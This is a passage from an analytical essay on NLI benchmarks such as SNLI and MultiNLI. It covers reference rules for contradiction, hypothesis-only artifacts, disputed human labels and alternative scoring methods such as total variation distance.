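- They gave an SNLI hypothesis to a language model as a new caption and asked for a true, a possibly true and a false alternative, using much the same instructions as SNLI's workers had received. They then paired each new sentence with the original SNLI premise, in both orders.

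They generated data with two Llama models and a version of DeepSeek-R1, and used DeepSeek's sentences for the main test. The model being tested was a variant of RoBERTa trained on a mixture of SNLI and DeepSeek's pairs. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 90.7% on SNLI's own test set. The main results cover 15 patterns with roughly 2,400 to 3,100 pairs each, all built from pairs that the model had labeled correctly. Six of the patterns show the range:

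| Known labels | New pair | Strict conditional | Model agrees | Existential import | Model agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *P* contradicts *H* | *H*, then *P* | Contradiction | 79.5% | Not entailment | 99.6% |
| *P* entails *H*₁, which contradicts *H*₂ | *H*₂, then *P* | Contradiction | 74.3% | Not entailment | 99.9% |
| *P* entails *H* | *H*, then *P* | No prediction | – | Not contradiction | 97.6% |
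| *P* is neutral towards *H* | *H*, then *P* | Not contradiction | 91.3% | No prediction | – |
| *P* entails *H*₁, which entails *H*₂ | *P*, then *H*₂ | Entailment | 96.8% | Entailment | 96.8% |
| *P* entails *H*₁ and is neutral towards *H*₂ | *H*₁, then *H*₂ | Neutral | 95.6% | Neutral | 95.6% |

Blanck and colleagues concluded that existential import was more compatible with the model's answers, though they could not fully separate the two readings.

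The results don't support even this cautious preference. The prediction "not entailment" is much easier to satisfy than "contradiction", since random guessing would satisfy it two thirds of the time. A model that always answered neutral would fully satisfy existential import on 10 of the 12 patterns for which that reading makes a prediction, compared with 8 of 12 for the strict conditional.

The readings differ only when a premise is impossible, and people seldom write impossible captions. A hypothesis such as "a man is asleep" can be true, so existential import also requires a contradiction when it becomes the premise after the swap. If the original hypotheses were possible, the 20.1% of swapped contradictions that the model labeled neutral are failures under both readings. They would favour existential import only if the hypotheses were impossible, which Blanck and colleagues did not check.

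The rate also depends on the training data. Agreement on swapped contradictions rose from 79.5% to 87.3% when pairs from the larger Llama model replaced DeepSeek's share of the training pairs, even though these test pairs consist entirely of SNLI sentences. Some of the failures may simply be lapses. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split hypotheses into smaller statements. A premise that entails the whole hypothesis must also entail each of these statements, but they found that large language models still gave inconsistent answers.

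The only evidence from human labels comes from 100 new pairs that two of the researchers labeled. Twenty of these combined a premise with a sentence that Llama had generated from one of the premise's hypotheses. For 5 of the 20, the researchers agreed on a label that both readings rule out. One premise had boys stretching their legs while sitting in a circle on a gym floor, and the hypothesis was "The group is sitting down quietly." The chain of labels implied a contradiction, but both researchers chose neutral. They attributed nearly all such cases to the exact meaning of a word or to how plausible the hypothesis was. On pairs of this kind, with sentences from the same Llama model, RoBERTa's labels broke the readings' predictions at most 7% of the time. RoBERTa probably did not reason more carefully than the people who designed the test, so its consistency may have another source.

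### The logical reading and the reference rule

Blanck and colleagues also read 100 of the swapped contradictions. Of the 50 that the model had labeled neutral, 25 now had a phrase like "The man" in the premise and "A man" in the hypothesis. Of the 50 that it had labeled a contradiction, 8 had this form. If these samples are typical, the model labeled as neutral about 44% of the swapped pairs with this form and 13% of the others.

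That looks like a difference in reference. "A man" followed by "the man" suggests one person, while the reverse order allows for two. Under the open-reference rule, the swapped pair would then be neutral, as was probably the case for many of the one-way contradictions in SICK. The strict conditional could still be the right reading. Blanck and colleagues assumed that a sentence always expresses the same proposition, but under the same-situation rule, the meaning of "A man is asleep" depends on which man the other sentence introduced.

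The two choices can be made independently:

| Pair | Reference rule | Strict conditional | Existential import |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat, Pacific / Atlantic | Same-situation | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| Boat, Pacific / Atlantic | Open-reference | Neutral | Neutral |
| Man taller than himself / a dog is barking | Either | Entailment and contradiction | Neutral |

Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, in *What Kind of Natural Language Inference are NLP Systems Learning* (2019), treated whether to apply the same-situation rule and how strictly to reason as a single choice between "loose" and "precise" reasoning. Their example was the SNLI pair about a man selling donuts and a woman drinking coffee, which is labeled a contradiction only because of the same-situation rule. They pointed out that in a legal text, "a man" and "a woman" would only mean that some man and some woman exist. But reasoning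 that follows the same-situation rule can also be completely strict.

They also cited four models that lost 31 to 34 points of accuracy when moved from SNLI to SICK, and partly attributed this to SICK's stricter notion of inference. But the same models lost 27 to 30 points on MultiNLI, which they say uses the same definition of inference as SNLI. Most of the loss on SICK therefore probably has another cause.

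If SNLI did follow existential import, a program that followed the strict conditional would lose credit on impossible premises by answering entailment or contradiction where the gold label was neutral. Its answers would still be consistent with the checkers' instructions, which state the strict conditional and do not cover captions that fit no photo. In practice, the program would lose almost no credit. Blanck and colleagues cite a check of 1,000 pairs from e-SNLI, the version of SNLI with explanations, in which no premise contradicted itself. The choice of reference rule affects far more of the labels.

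### What the hypothesis gives away

A model can satisfy many of the consistency tests without comparing the two sentences. In 8 of the 15 patterns, the second sentence of the new pair had already been a hypothesis, and repeating that sentence's old label would satisfy both readings every time. Blanck and colleagues noticed that the model's answers leaned towards the old label. But when a sentence entailed by a neutral hypothesis was paired with the original premise, the model changed its answer from entailment to neutral in 38% of cases.

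Repeating a label is a promising strategy because the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words, on only the hypotheses (*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, 2018). It correctly labeled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs, and 53.9% and 52.3% of the pairs in MultiNLI's two test sets. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34% to 35%.

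The clues come from how people write hypotheses to order:

| Label | Clues in the hypothesis | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Words such as "tall", "sad" and "favorite"; causes and purposes, often with "because"; greater length | The writer adds a plausible detail that the premise does not mention |
| Contradiction | "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing"; in SNLI also "sleeping" and "cat" | The writer negates the premise, picks an activity that excludes most others, or replaces a dog |

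Half of SNLI's hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) examined part of the corpus and found that 88% of hypotheses containing "favorite" were neutral and 84% of those containing "sleeping" were contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues suspected that the worked example had encouraged some of these habits, since its neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, "to catch a stick". No single clue word is very common, so the classifier's score depends on many small regularities.

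This does not make any label wrong. A sleeping dog cannot be running through a field under either modal reading. But it does make a high score weaker evidence that a model has learned an answering rule, because a model can get many labels right without applying one to the pair. Gururangan and colleagues split SNLI's test set by whether fastText had labelled each pair correctly. The best of three full models, which saw both sentences, scored 93.4% on the pairs fastText got right and 72.7% on those where the clues had led it to the wrong label. The second score is far above chance, so the model evidently used the premise.

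Hypotheses written by language models can give away their labels even more than those written by people. Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral, then trained BERT on the resulting hypotheses alone. It reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 had used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. Blanck and colleagues chose DeepSeek's data partly because its hypotheses gave away less about the labels, but their model still scored about 77% when given only the hypothesis, compared with 92.4% for the full model.

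Newer benchmarks may avoid the problem, though this is hard to establish. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a benchmark on Southeast Asian culture, tested two 27-billion-parameter Gemma models on the hypotheses alone. Their F1 scores fell to between 21% and 29%, and the paper takes these below-chance results as a sign that the data contains no simple clues. But a model that always gives one answer scores only about 17% if F1 is averaged over three equally common labels, so the low scores could also come from models that nearly always choose neutral when they have no premise. Training a classifier such as fastText on the hypotheses would be a harder test.

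### Whether models use the premise

A model that sees both sentences may not rely on a clue in the data. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 300 SNLI pairs whose labels a simpler model had guessed, mostly from clues of this kind, and rewrote the premises so that the labels changed. For example, "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" went from contradiction to entailment when they moved the girl in the premise from a green field to the Sahara. A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI gave the new label about 73% of the time on average. The rate was 78% for changes from neutral to contradiction and 78% for the reverse, but only 42% for changes from neutral to entailment. So the model did use the premise, though it often still labeled hypotheses written to be neutral as neutral when the new premise entailed them.

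Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced premises with randomly chosen ones, which should usually make a pair neutral. They left out SNLI because they judged only 70% of 50 random SNLI pairs neutral, compared with all 50 for MultiNLI. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard, and the hypothesis describes a person in a hat walking over rough ground. They labeled the pair a contradiction because they took both sentences to be about the same person, as SNLI's labels seemed to require.

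On MultiNLI, Elazar and colleagues counted how often models changed an answer of entailment or contradiction when the premise was replaced with an unrelated one. Twelve models trained on the corpus did so between 47% and 82% of the time. GPT-3 did so 93% of the time without examples, but only 62% when given nine examples from MultiNLI, even though its accuracy on the benchmark improved. Elazar and colleagues interpret unchanged answers as evidence that a model does not use the premise. This is convincing for entailments, but a model that has learned to label unrelated sentences as contradictions would also keep that label, even if it did use the premise.

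They then added mismatched pairs labeled neutral to T5-large's training data. With this training, the model changed its answer for 99.7% of the unrelated premises, up from 71.5%, but its accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at 89.3%.

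## Whether model errors follow a defensible reading

A model that uses both sentences can still miss the gold label because the label is an annotation error, because the model followed another defensible answering rule, or because it misjudged the pair. If the gold label for the boat pair is contradiction, a model that answers "neutral" may have followed the open-reference rule, but one that answers "entailment" has misjudged the pair. If careless clicks had made entailment the gold label, "neutral" and "contradiction" would both count as errors, although a reader could defend either.

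An accuracy score counts all these errors the same way. To distinguish them, we need evidence of how people labelled the same pair and how the model labels related pairs.

### Forty predictions by a large model

Developers of large language models have mostly stopped reporting NLI scores. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) tested whether NLI benchmarks were still useful for such models. They used SNLI, MultiNLI, ANLI, HANS (sentences built from templates to defeat shortcuts such as word overlap) and αNLI, in which the model picks the better of two explanations. They tested six models, Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and three models from Mistral. All six were base models, which are trained to continue text but not further trained to follow instructions.

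The prompt listed the label names as lettered options without defining them, and the researchers took the letter with the highest probability as the answer. Without worked examples, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. A single example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten. The examples had to teach the models both the format and the answering rule, so the improvement does not show which they had lacked. The best models reached 80% to 90% on some benchmarks but stayed below 70% on ANLI.

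To see what was left to improve, Madaan and colleagues reviewed 40 of the largest Llama model's predictions on MultiNLI. They found some room for interpretation in every pair and concluded that most of the predictions counted as mistakes were cases on which people might disagree too. In one pair, a speaker says you could annex Cuba "but they wouldn't like that a bit", and the hypothesis is that annexing Cuba is a great idea. The gold label is contradiction, and 69 of ChaosNLI's hundred annotators agreed, but 31 chose neutral, as the model did. Both sentences concern the same annexation, so the dispute is about how implausible a hypothesis must be to count as a contradiction. Neutral is defensible because an idea can be great for one country and unwelcome to another, but the speaker doesn't sound enthusiastic, which supports contradiction.

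In another example, the premise is that the speaker expected working on Liddy's campaign to be better than working on Bob's. The hypothesis is that the speaker expected to like Liddy's campaign the best. The model predicted entailment, the label that 66 of the 100 annotators chose. The gold label is neutral, which is right if there was a third campaign.

These published examples are persuasive, but they all come from ChaosNLI, where every pair had already split the original five annotators three to two. If the rest of the 40 came from there too, the researchers were bound to find room for interpretation whichever label the model had chosen. Madaan and colleagues also give an example in which the model correctly predicted the gold label, contradiction, but 48 annotators chose entailment and only 40 chose contradiction. A fairer review would mix right and wrong predictions and hide which was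 which from the reviewers.

### Scores on the old and new labels

Madaan and colleagues also scored the models on the ChaosNLI pairs, first with the original gold labels and then with the most common of the hundred new votes:

| Model | MultiNLI, old | MultiNLI, new | SNLI, old | SNLI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 51.0% | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.7% | 67.5% | 60.4% | 58.5% |
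| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.0% | 69.7% | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 53.2% | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.0% | 51.5% | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60.2% | 67.0% | 64.9% | 67.8% |

The new labels raised the average score by 4.1 points on MultiNLI and 0.6 points on SNLI. (The paper's own averages do not match its rows and give a rise of about five points on MultiNLI.)

Between 16% and 52% of the largest model's misses on the old MultiNLI labels agreed with the larger panel's new labels. The model missed 575 of the 1,599 old labels and 485 of the new ones, which is 90 fewer. The most common label had changed for 508 pairs. On those pairs, the model must have matched the new label at least 90 times, if it never matched the old one, and at most 299 times, if it matched the old label on the other 209.

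The gain does not show that the model answers by the same rule as the panel. Entailment is much more common among the new MultiNLI labels, so a model that tended to predict entailment in general would also have gained.

Models trained on MultiNLI, such as RoBERTa, scored lower on its new labels than on the old ones, but seven of the nine larger models that Lee and colleagues tested scored higher, one of them by 9.1 points. The larger models were trained on fewer MultiNLI labels, or on none as far as anyone knows, so high scores on the old labels probably partly reflect familiarity with them. RoBERTa scored 3.4 points higher than the largest Llama model on the old labels and 6.2 points lower on the new ones.

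### Errors on pairs that divide people

The largest Llama model's accuracy fell steadily as the entropy of the human votes rose. The smallest model showed a weaker trend, perhaps because it made so many mistakes on clear pairs. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 vision-language models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on their neutral SNLI pairs with captions and photographs. They found a similar pattern, with the highest accuracy on pairs with a unanimous or nearly unanimous vote.

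For the captions, the models matched the new majority label 70% to 91% of the time. Most of these labels were still neutral, which makes the scores less impressive. At least 31 of the 221 were not neutral, so a model that always answered "neutral" could have scored as much as 86%.

With photographs, accuracy fell to between 45% and 62%, and the models were worst at contradictions. They identified between 3 and 33 of the 79 pairs that annotators labelled contradictions after seeing the photograph. Riedler and colleagues took this as a sign that the models are poor at noticing visual evidence against a hypothesis. Some of the missed contradictions may be defensible, because the prompt defined a contradiction as "definitely false given the image", and a strict reader might hesitate to call a hypothesis about a girl's parents false just because they are outside the frame. But the models also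 chose entailment too often, which a strict reading of the definition cannot explain.

Neither Madaan and colleagues nor Riedler and colleagues publish a table of which wrong label the models chose for each gold label, so their results don't show how many text errors confuse neutral with contradiction. The false contradictions in RefNLI come closer to showing this, though they mostly involve irrelevant sentences. The models tested are also well behind the strongest of 2026.

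In *MERGE*, Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) tested 17 NLI-trained models on 9,901 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. All 17 got the same 30 pairs wrong, and 66% of those pairs had high label variation. In one such pair, the premise is that a man and a woman "sign copies of books for people", and the hypothesis is that two people sign copies of their latest novel. Three of the five annotators chose entailment, presumably because people usually sign books they wrote.

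How striking the 66% is depends on what counts as high variation. Only about 15% of pairs in the development sets have a gold label with just three votes, but about 42% have at least one dissenting vote. The 66% is also imprecise because it is based on only 30 pairs.

Zgreabăn and colleagues used only pairs whose sentences shared a noun, verb or adjective, which probably excluded many of the pairs on which the same-situation rule matters most. The race car pair, for example, shares only the word "a". Contradictions made up 20% of their SNLI pairs, compared with about a third of the full corpus. The models had also learned from labels like those they missed, so when all 17 models missed the same pair, an odd gold label is a more natural explanation than a rival rule that every model had learned.

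### When the gold label is wrong

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to find mislabelled examples in existing datasets and estimated that 6% to 21% of the labels were wrong. When a model was more than 95% confident in a different label, over two thirds of the original labels were human errors. Correcting the labels raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%.

A model's confident disagreement with a label is a good reason to check the label, but not enough to overturn it, because up to a third of the labels that models confidently disagreed with were not errors. A model that firmly followed the open-reference rule would also disagree confidently with SNLI's label for the boat example.

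Errors are easier to establish when a benchmark's rule is explicit. FOLIO is a set of short stories with conclusions to be judged true, false or unknown, and it includes a translation of every sentence into formal logic. A program can then check whether the conclusion follows from the formulas. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, inspected the 275 examples in one part of FOLIO and found that 117 contained incorrect formulas. They also corrected 17 of the true, false or unknown labels. (They give this as 8.4%, but 17 of 275 is 6.2%.)

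After the corrections, the accuracy of three language models at translating English into logic rose by 11 to 23 percentage points. This gain may be partly due to the prompts, since the models received a corrected vocabulary of logical terms along with the corrected answers. It does not measure accuracy at choosing the label, and changing 17 labels could move a model's score on the inference task by at most about 6 points.

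Brunello and colleagues separately counted ambiguous sentences, which they defined as sentences with several defensible, non-equivalent translations. They found 49, and the official formula was also wrong for 37 of them. An ambiguous example can therefore have a label or formula that fits none of its readings.

SNLI has no formulas to check, so whether "contradiction" is an error for the boat pair depends on which reference rule one chooses. The nearest substitute for such a check is to ask annotators whether they stand by their own reasons, as VariErr did. This takes a lot of human time, so in *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) tried using language models instead. Four models wrote reasons for each possible label of VariErr's 500 pairs and scored how well each reason supported its label. A label with low scores was a suspected error.

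These scores were poor at finding errors. Zuo and colleagues ranked the labels by score and compared the rankings with the labels that annotators had themselves rejected. Average precision, which is high when the real errors come near the top, ranged from 13.6 to 26.8 across 12 set-ups. A random ranking scored 14.7, and an earlier method based on how a model learns each example scored 22.8. Only one set-up beat the earlier method, and the annotators had rejected 31 of the top 100 labels in that set-up's ranking.

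The models gave reasons for far too many labels. Three of them gave at least one reason for each of the three labels on every pair, while the human annotators gave reasons for an average of 1.76 labels. A language model's defense of its answer is therefore almost no evidence that the answer is defensible, and that evidence has to come from people.

### A test for defensible errors

A model's misses are good candidates for another defensible reading if they meet three conditions:

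1. *Human support.* A fair number of people chose the model's label for the same pair. One could require 20 of a hundred votes, the cut-off that Jiang and de Marneffe used for a live option. Ideally, those people also gave reasons and later stood by them.
2. *One rule.* The misses fit a single answering rule, and the model also follows that rule on pairs where it agrees with the gold label.
3. *Response to instructions.* Stating the benchmark's rule in the prompt removes the misses.

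Human support alone is a weak condition, because a difficult sentence may confuse people and models alike. The second condition is stricter, since each rule predicts a different pattern of errors against SNLI's labels:

| Rule the model follows | Expected misses | Pairs it should still get right |
|---|---|---|
| Open-reference rule | "Neutral" for contradictions about people or events with no link between them, such as the boats | Contradictions tied together by a name or by "the" |
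| Strict plausibility threshold | "Neutral" for contradictions that are only unlikely | Contradictions that are impossible if both sentences describe one scene |
| Loose plausibility threshold | "Contradiction" for neutral pairs with an improbable detail, such as the national anthem | Neutral pairs with an ordinary detail |
| Unsupported claims are false | "Contradiction" for any neutral pair that adds information | Entailments and plain contradictions |

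The model was strict about contradiction in the Cuba prediction and lenient about entailment in the Liddy prediction. Strict logic throughout would not produce both answers. A strict threshold for contradiction and a relaxed one for entailment would, but inconsistency could too, so many pairs are needed to tell the two explanations apart.

The study by Zgreabăn and colleagues contains some evidence that model errors are inconsistent. For each pair, they made variants by replacing a word that the two sentences shared, such as changing "girl" to "woman" in both. The replacements were meant to preserve the reasoning and the label, and manual checks found few failures. Models correctly classified 97% of the variants when they had classified the original pair correctly, and about 80% when they had missed it.

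A model that missed a pair because it followed another rule should usually miss the variants too, since a rule about reference does not depend on whether the sentences mention a girl or a woman. The 80% figure therefore suggests that many misses depended on particular words and were failures. A plausibility threshold could account for some of the changes, because replacing a word can make a hypothesis more or less likely. But the figure is an average over all kinds of misses, and few of these pairs were contradictions about unrelated scenes.

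### Putting the rule in the prompt

For SNLI, the third condition requires adding an instruction such as "Both sentences are captions for the same photograph." A model that had followed the open-reference rule should then change its answer for the boats from neutral to contradiction. A model with a strict plausibility threshold should still call the office pair neutral, because a man in an office could still be unemployed.

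The experiment also needs pairs whose labels should stay the same. For example, "two men are smiling" and "two men are laughing at the cats on the floor" should remain neutral even if both sentences describe one photograph, because the men can be smiling without laughing at the cats. If the instruction changed that pair to contradiction too, it would only have made the model predict contradiction more often. The filter that Chen and colleagues applied to their training data seems to have had a similar effect in favour of neutral.

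Another control is a prompt with an added sentence unrelated to reference, because irrelevant changes can strongly affect models' answers. One version of GPT-3 that Lee and colleagues tested scored 62.7% when the answer options were numbered and 49.3% when they were not, so a similar jump after adding the photograph sentence would prove little by itself.

Mentioning photographs might also prompt a model to recall SNLI pairs from its training data. Madaan and colleagues found almost no gain from such overlap in two models they had trained themselves, but other developers' models have different training data. Newly written pairs would avoid the problem.

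The outcome could still be hard to interpret. If the misses disappear, the model can apply the same-situation rule when told to, but it may have had no consistent rule beforehand. If they remain, the model may have failed to understand the pairs or not followed the instruction, so the second condition matters as much as the third. None of the studies above checks all three conditions.

### What chance would produce

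Some wrong answers will have human support by luck. Suppose a model mislabels 80 pairs, and people support exactly one of the two wrong labels for each pair. A model that picked between the wrong labels at random would choose the supported one about 40 times, with a standard deviation of √(80 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 4.5. A result of 44 would be consistent with random choice, which would do at least that well about 22% of the time. A result of 65 would be more than five standard deviations above the average and would practically rule out random choice.

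But a model that fails to understand a pair may fall back on "neutral" rather than choose at random, and neutral is the label that people most often support as an alternative. In Jiang and de Marneffe's count of heavily disputed MultiNLI pairs, contradiction had exactly one rival label on 237 pairs, and that rival was neutral on 205 (86%). If the 80 missed pairs were all contradictions of this kind, a model that always answered "neutral" would have human support on about 69 of them, so 65 would be unremarkable.

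A better comparison keeps the model's overall habits and breaks only the link to particular pairs:

1. Group the missed pairs by gold label.
2. Shuffle the model's wrong answers within each group.
3. Count how many of the shuffled answers have human support.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the results with the real count.

If the model's real answers have clearly more support than the shuffled ones, the model is responding to something in the pairs that people also respond to. If every wrong answer in a group is "neutral", shuffling changes nothing. The count then reflects only the model's tendency to answer "neutral", and only the other two conditions can help.

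### Four scores for one answer

A benchmark could also change how it scores disputed pairs. The pair about experienced boat pilots, with 7 votes for entailment, 45 for neutral and 48 for contradiction, shows what is at stake. Each possible answer would score as follows:

| Scoring method | "Entailment" | "Neutral" | "Contradiction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label as gold label | 0 | 0 | 1 |
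| Neutral and contradiction merged | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Any label with at least 20 votes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total variation distance (lower is better) | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Scoring against the gold label needs the fewest votes, only a few per pair, and gives a clear target. On this pair, however, three votes out of a hundred decide whether an answer gets full credit or none.

Merging neutral and contradiction into one label removes the dispute between them. HANS scores answers as entailment or non-entailment, and the early RTE contests in effect did the same. Merging needs no extra votes, and in SNLI it would remove nearly two in five disagreements between annotators, though the more common disputes between entailment and neutral would remain. But the benchmark would no longer test whether a model can tell a false claim from an unsupported one, so merging would be a bad choice for a fact-checking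 program. In RefNLI, for example, every false contradiction would count as correct.

Accepting a set of labels keeps the three-way distinction on clear pairs and relaxes it on disputed ones. AmbiEnt, a collection of ambiguous pairs published in 2023, takes a similar approach. Linguists gave each pair the labels that its different readings support, rather than the labels that received enough votes. This is a better basis because it excludes popular misreadings, but it requires expert time for every pair.

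If votes decide which labels are defensible, someone has to choose a cut-off. In the pilots example, a cut-off of 20 votes out of 100 excludes entailment, while a cut-off of 5 includes it. Five annotators are too few for this method, because accepting every label that any of them chose would include entailment about 30% of the time.

Scoring against sets of acceptable labels also rewards caution. Neutral had at least 20 votes on 572 of Jiang and de Marneffe's 604 heavily disputed pairs, so a model that always answered "neutral" would get full credit on 95% of them. A benchmark that used this method would have to report the always-neutral score next to the models' scores, or ask models to name every acceptable label and penalize extra ones.

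### Comparing whole distributions

*Total variation distance* compares the model's probabilities with the label distribution. If the model gives the three labels probabilities *q*₁, *q*₂ and *q*₃ and the annotators' shares are *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, then

*distance* = ½ (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + |*p*₃ − *q*₃|).

It is the share of votes that would have to move to another label to make the two distributions equal. It runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. (Lee and colleagues use the same formula under the name distribution calibration error.) An answer of "neutral" puts all the probability on one label, so for the pilots pair the distance is

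½ (0.07 + 0.55 + 0.48) = 0.55.

For "contradiction" the distance is ½ (0.07 + 0.45 + 0.52) = 0.52. "Neutral" and "contradiction" are almost equally good answers, which fairly reflects the votes, and "entailment" is far worse at 0.93. A model that divides its probability equally between neutral and contradiction does much better than either answer, with a distance of 0.07.

The method needs many votes per pair. Even a model that predicted the true shares for the pilots pair exactly would be about 0.05 away from a panel of one hundred on average, because each panel is a random sample. With a panel of five, the average distance would be about 0.23. Riedler and colleagues report average distances of 0.19 to 0.34 for captions and 0.39 to 0.56 for photographs, using five votes per pair. Some of that distance comes from the small panels rather than the models, although sampling adds less on pairs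 with more agreement than the pilots pair.

Measuring distance from the annotators' votes also rewards hedging. A model that ignored the text and always gave each label a probability of one third would be 0.26 from the votes on the pilots pair, about half the distance of either sensible single answer. On a unanimous pair, it would be 0.67 away. The average distance over a benchmark therefore depends heavily on how many disputed pairs the benchmark contains.

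Most importantly, the target includes the annotators' mistakes. The seven votes for entailment on the pilots pair count as much as any other seven votes. Zuo and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on all of VariErr's labels, then without the labels that annotators had rejected on reflection. They expected the cleaner labels to bring the models closer to ChaosNLI's distributions, but both models moved further away. Removing labels may have made the training data too one-sided, or ChaosNLI's votes may contain the same kind of errors. In either case, training on labels that annotators would reject on reflection can bring a model closer to ChaosNLI's distributions.

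Madaan and colleagues compared distributions with a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Larger models were closer to the human votes than smaller ones, whereas Nie and colleagues had found no such benefit in 2020 models. But even the best models were much further from the human votes than a second group of people was. (The abstract says the models' "similarity" to people was higher, but the results show that this means the distance.) Madaan and colleagues suggested tracking this distance as developers train new models.

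A match between a model's label distribution and the annotators' does not show what rules produced them. Half the annotators may follow one rule and half another, while a model reaches the same 50-50 split because it is uncertain between the two labels. The 2025 Learning with Disagreements task, a public contest in predicting how people will label texts, included VariErr and partly addressed this by scoring systems on both the distribution of labels and the labels of each individual annotator. Predicting individuals' labels is a harder test of whether a system has learned the habits of different readers, but it requires data in which the same people label many pairs. SNLI and MultiNLI were not built for that, since each pair has at most a handful of votes from a large and changing pool of workers.
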